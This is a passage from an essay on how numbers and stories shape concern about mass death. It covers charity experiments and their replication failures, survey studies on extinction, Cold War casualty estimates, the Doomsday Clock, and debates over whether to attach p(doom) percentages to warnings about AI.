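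Donors who saw both the girl's story and the statistics gave 40% less than those who saw only her story, even though they had all the same reasons to give and more. The statistics may have reminded them of all the children their money wouldn't reach. Or the figures may have put them in a calculating frame of mind, which the researchers tested separately. Before reading the letter, some people did sums, such as working out how far an object moves in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down what they felt when they heard words like "baby". People who had done sums gave the girl an average of $1.19, and people who had described their feelings gave her $2.34. Donations in response to the statistics averaged about $1.50 after either task.

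Telling people about the bias didn't help the larger group either. After a short lesson on how people favor specific victims over statistics, donations to the girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims barely changed. Small and colleagues wrote that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," though they thought this reading was probably too simple. Kahn's critics had said something very similar about calculation.

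*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) left out statistics and varied only the number of children, all of whom had names and photographs. In one experiment, 168 Swedish students received 70 kronor each and donated an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. The difference is weak evidence because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. In a second experiment, 107 students gave an average of 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, so donations fell by about a seventh while the number of children in need grew eightfold.

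The researchers also put sensors on the cheek muscle people use to smile. Its activity fell sharply between one child and two, and slightly further with eight. But signs of negative feeling did not fall, and were highest with eight children, though not significantly so. Apparently only the pleasant feeling that goes with helping someone faded. A reader of a casualty table isn't helping anyone, so this fading may have little to do with whether the table horrifies them.

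The decline disappeared when the researchers presented the children as a family. Students said they would give 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children and 32.1 kronor to the same eight in one family photograph. The larger amount was about what they would give to a single child.

Only the last experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues resembles casualty accounting. They asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine serving on a civil defense committee after a train carrying toxic chemicals had derailed. One plan had an even chance of killing 40 or 60 people, and the other had an even chance of killing 150 or none. About half the students chose the second plan, although it would kill 75 people on average and the first would kill 50.

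For other students, the researchers replaced "none" with the death of one man, John Davis, a chemical engineer who would help with the cleanup, and included his portrait. This raised the average toll only from 75 to 75.5, but the share of students choosing the plan fell to 34%. "One specific death made it seem all too real," one student explained. The students could all have worked out the averages, but many evidently cared more about the chance that nobody would die, which isn't foolish, and adding one named death removed that chance. It also moved students towards the plan with fewer expected deaths, so vivid details don't always lead people away from the choice that the arithmetic favours.

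### Repeating the experiments

These findings became standard advice for charities, but several have not held up. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments with the little girl and records it as a failure. In that attempt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found practically no difference between responses to the girl and responses to the statistics. An average across 22 older experiments had already shown only a weak advantage for identified victims, a correlation of 0.05. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the correlation to 0.002.

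An influential Israeli experiment found that people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight. When other researchers repeated it with 1,835 Americans, people offered about the same amount for the single child as for the group. The repeat was flawed because the donations were imaginary and capped at $5. Many participants offered the full amount, which could have hidden a difference.

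*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a review of the field led by René Bekkers in Amsterdam. The reviewers concluded that the advantage of a single named victim had failed to replicate both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the result. In 13% of the papers they could check automatically for statistical errors, an error changed whether a result counted as significant, and 70% of those errors favored the researchers' hypothesis.

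Feelings seem easier to change than donations. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), seeing pictures and stories of a child changed how participants felt but didn't make them more willing to give. One study found that willingness to give fell as the number of victims increased.

Other experiments test whether the proportion of lives saved affects people's judgments. An aid program that saves 4,500 people saves 41% of a group of 11,000 but less than 2% of a group of 250,000. In the first two experiments of *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, people judged such a program more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated both experiments with a total of 4,799 people. Two repeats of one experiment agreed with the original, but in three repeats of the other,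 people instead preferred to save the smaller proportion.

So severe numbing is now in serious doubt, at least as a general rule. The evidence for mild numbing has held up better. Even in the failed replication with the sick children, participants gave no more to a group of eight than to one child, though they would have given far more if their concern had kept pace with the number. A large toll probably doesn't make people care less than they would about a single victim, but it can't be relied on to make them care much more.

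Figures about how much good a donation does have similarly little effect. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined studies of charities' effectiveness and found that people who believe a charity is effective give more to it (a correlation of 0.42). But when experimenters changed how effective a charity appeared, donations barely changed (0.03). Perhaps people who already like a charity assume it works. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, call the evidence on rational appeals inconclusive.

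In "unit asking", a charity first asks people what they would give to help one child, and then what they would give to help all of the children. According to Lake, the technique has survived replication. This suggests that a number may influence people more if they have first decided what one life is worth to them.

### The last fifth of humanity

Charity experiments involve a few children, or at most a few million. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked roughly 2,500 people in Britain and the United States about much larger losses. Adapting Derek Parfit's three-way comparison, they asked participants to consider no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%.

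Participants overwhelmingly thought that extinction was bad and that people should prevent it. But when the researchers asked which difference was greater, most chose the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying, and only about a quarter chose the one between 80% and 100% dying.

Anyone who simply counts deaths would give the same answer, so it isn't necessarily a sign of numbing. Of the 8.2 billion people alive, the first step kills about 6.6 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the second step was worse because of the lost future, which a death toll doesn't include.

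The answers changed with the description of the catastrophe. Nearly half of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, and the result was similar when the victims were an animal species. About half found it uniquely bad when the researchers spelled out the long-term consequences for humanity, and about three-quarters did when the future that people would lose was going to be wonderful. The percentage of people affected was the same throughout. Participants had apparently been thinking of the immediate deaths, and a sentence or two about the future was enough to change many of their minds.

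A speaker who says that AI might kill everyone may be thinking of the end of human history while the audience imagines a very large disaster. A more exact p(doom) wouldn't correct the misunderstanding.

### A table, a town and a book

The Office of Technology Assessment used both numbers and description in its 1979 study for the Senate. An appendix summarized the government's secret calculations by giving the percentages of Americans a Soviet attack would kill.

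| Soviet targets | Lower estimates | Higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos only | 1–3% | 8–10% |
| Nuclear forces, other military sites and the economy | 35–50% | 59–77% |
| The same, after Americans evacuate the cities | 10–26% | 32–43% |

The ranges are wide because the assumptions differ. The 35% figure is for an attack by Soviet forces on ordinary alert, with 90% of Americans reaching a shelter. The 77% figure is for an attack in which every weapon explodes at ground level, which produces the most fallout, and nobody shelters. The United States had roughly 225 million people in 1979, so these percentages equal 79 million and 173 million deaths. The appendix gives no best estimate. Its advice is to compare the attacks with one another and not to rely on the absolute numbers, because most of what the models left out would have raised the toll.

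This is candid, but few people can picture the difference between 35% and 77% of a country. So the office also commissioned a short story from the writer Nan Randall to give readers a more concrete idea of what survivors would face. It is set in Charlottesville, Virginia, which isn't bombed but has to cope with refugees, radiation sickness and a shrinking food supply.

Randall could describe things that the analysts couldn't calculate. According to the appendix, nobody had even properly formulated the questions about national recovery, let alone answered them. The story makes one war vivid, which the table doesn't do for any of the many wars it covers. But the story follows only one town, so readers can't tell whether other towns would do better or worse.

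Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which first appeared in The New Yorker in 1982, relied much more on description. Schell took readers through what a one-megaton bomb would do to New York, then what a full-scale war would do to the living world. He used many numbers for distances, winds and megatons, but refused to base his case on a probability of extinction. He conceded that scientists couldn't be certain a nuclear war would end the species, but argued that people should morally treat the possibility as if it were a certainty, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake if it happened.

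Schell gave a 1% chance of extinction the same weight as certain extinction, whereas an expected-value calculation would give it a hundredth of that weight. His argument can't be accused of spurious precision, because it contains no estimate. But it is also useless for choosing between two policies that both leave some chance of extinction, as any realistic policy would have in 1982.

It is hard to say what effect Schell's essays or the Senate study had. In June 1982, a few months after the essays appeared, around a million people demonstrated in New York against nuclear weapons. But the campaign to freeze the arms race was already two years old, and Reagan administration officials had frightened many people by talking about how to fight a nuclear war. No one tested whether the Senate study's table affected senators differently from its story. Richard Nixon's alarm at casualty estimates in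 the White House shows that figures could move at least one reader, although as president he would have had to order any nuclear strike himself.

### A clock without a probability

The Doomsday Clock looks like a measurement of danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, has printed it since 1947 and moves the hands closer to midnight when its experts think the world is in greater danger. The artist Martyl Langsdorf originally set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the cover. The Bulletin moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and had it at 89 seconds in January 2025.

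No one can say how much danger a second on the Doomsday Clock represents. The clock showed more than 11 times as many seconds to midnight in 1991 as in 2025, but the Bulletin wasn't claiming that the danger had grown elevenfold. When the Bulletin moves the clock from 90 seconds to 89, it announces a change of about 1% in a quantity that has no unit. The hands didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the magazine could react. By the standard they apply to p(doom), critics should object strongly to the clock too.

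The Doomsday Clock causes much less offense than p(doom), probably because people understand its purpose. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, called the clock effective because "everyone understood it as asking politicians to reverse course". On this view, people forgive a made-up number if they know what its publishers want done. That is one person's opinion, and history doesn't show whether the clock worked. The world's nuclear arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads while it was running, and nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

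The Doomsday Clock's vagueness protects it from misuse, since nobody multiplies its setting by the world's population to get an expected death toll. But the same vagueness means no event could prove the clock wrong. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years says much more and risks more embarrassment.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from other harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the passage and disputes the editorial. The editorial's complaint depends on the assumption that people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

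*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

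The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments, out of three, that used this measure. The headlines had no consistent effect on worry about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the result was just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons and didn't recur in a follow-up with 4,800 people. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

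This is good evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction crowd out other worries, at least in the short run. But reading a few headlines in a survey may not have the same effect as months of news coverage, and all three experiments took place in the first half of 2024. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test the effect of putting a number on p(doom), since they varied the subject of the headlines and didn't compare the same warning with and without a percentage.

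In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also compared messages on different subjects, testing them on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction had failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of the world to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill us all had more than 150 million views in two days. This is some evidence against their theory, but views don't show lasting engagement, and they could fairly reply that people were already anxious about jobs and data centers.

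### With the percentage or without it

To test what the number adds, a researcher would have to give one group Evan Hubinger's statement as he wrote it and another group the same words without ">10%". A third group could read that the risk is "serious". The researcher could then measure fear, belief and willingness to act separately, since a figure might raise one and lower another. None of the experiments described here did this.

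The events of September 2026 came closest to testing whether numbers make people take mass death seriously, but the comparison is poor because Coxon's post, which had no percentage, and Hubinger's reply, which did, came from people in very different positions. At most, the events show that a warning can reach the public without a percentage.

Opinion polls have the same problem. Americans were becoming more worried about AI long before that week. The Pew Research Center found that 50% were more concerned than excited about it in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Even a sharp jump between polls in August and October 2026 couldn't be credited to Hubinger's figure, because within five days the public also heard Coxon's accusations, senators expressing alarm, and the head of Anthropic calling for a slowdown.

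Some people who want the public to worry about AI think that quoting probabilities is counterproductive. The main essay in the same forum thread argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching one to a claim that already sounds strange makes both easier to reject. It recommends plain phrases such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", which is nearly what Coxon wrote. One reader replied that the number had once been useful because longtermists had a reputation for demanding huge sums to prevent tiny risks, and people could see from a figure like 10% that this risk was not tiny. Both views are plausible guesses about how strangers will react.

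### Fear without instructions

A number might also frighten people without giving them anything to do. Forlini describes a friend, an arts reporter, who asked a group chat for "any thoughts on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini had no good answer. Coxon addressed his appeal to other AI researchers, and Forlini thought his post was "more likely to create anxiety than change". The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill has similarly objected that the p(doom) figure spreads fear without telling people how to respond.

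Forlini and Lorenz were criticizing a post that had no figure in it, so leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem. An estimate doesn't have to include advice, either. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a hurricane can leave evacuation routes to the mayor, but only if the mayor has a plan, and people who hear about a hurricane already know roughly what to do. In September 2026 there was no accepted plan for superintelligence, and Hubinger had said as much about his own company.

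Another commenter in the thread thought p(doom) encourages fatalism, because people may take it for "a quantitative fact of nature", like a constant in physics. Separate estimates for different policies avoid this, and the arts reporter could at least use them to decide what to ask her senator for.
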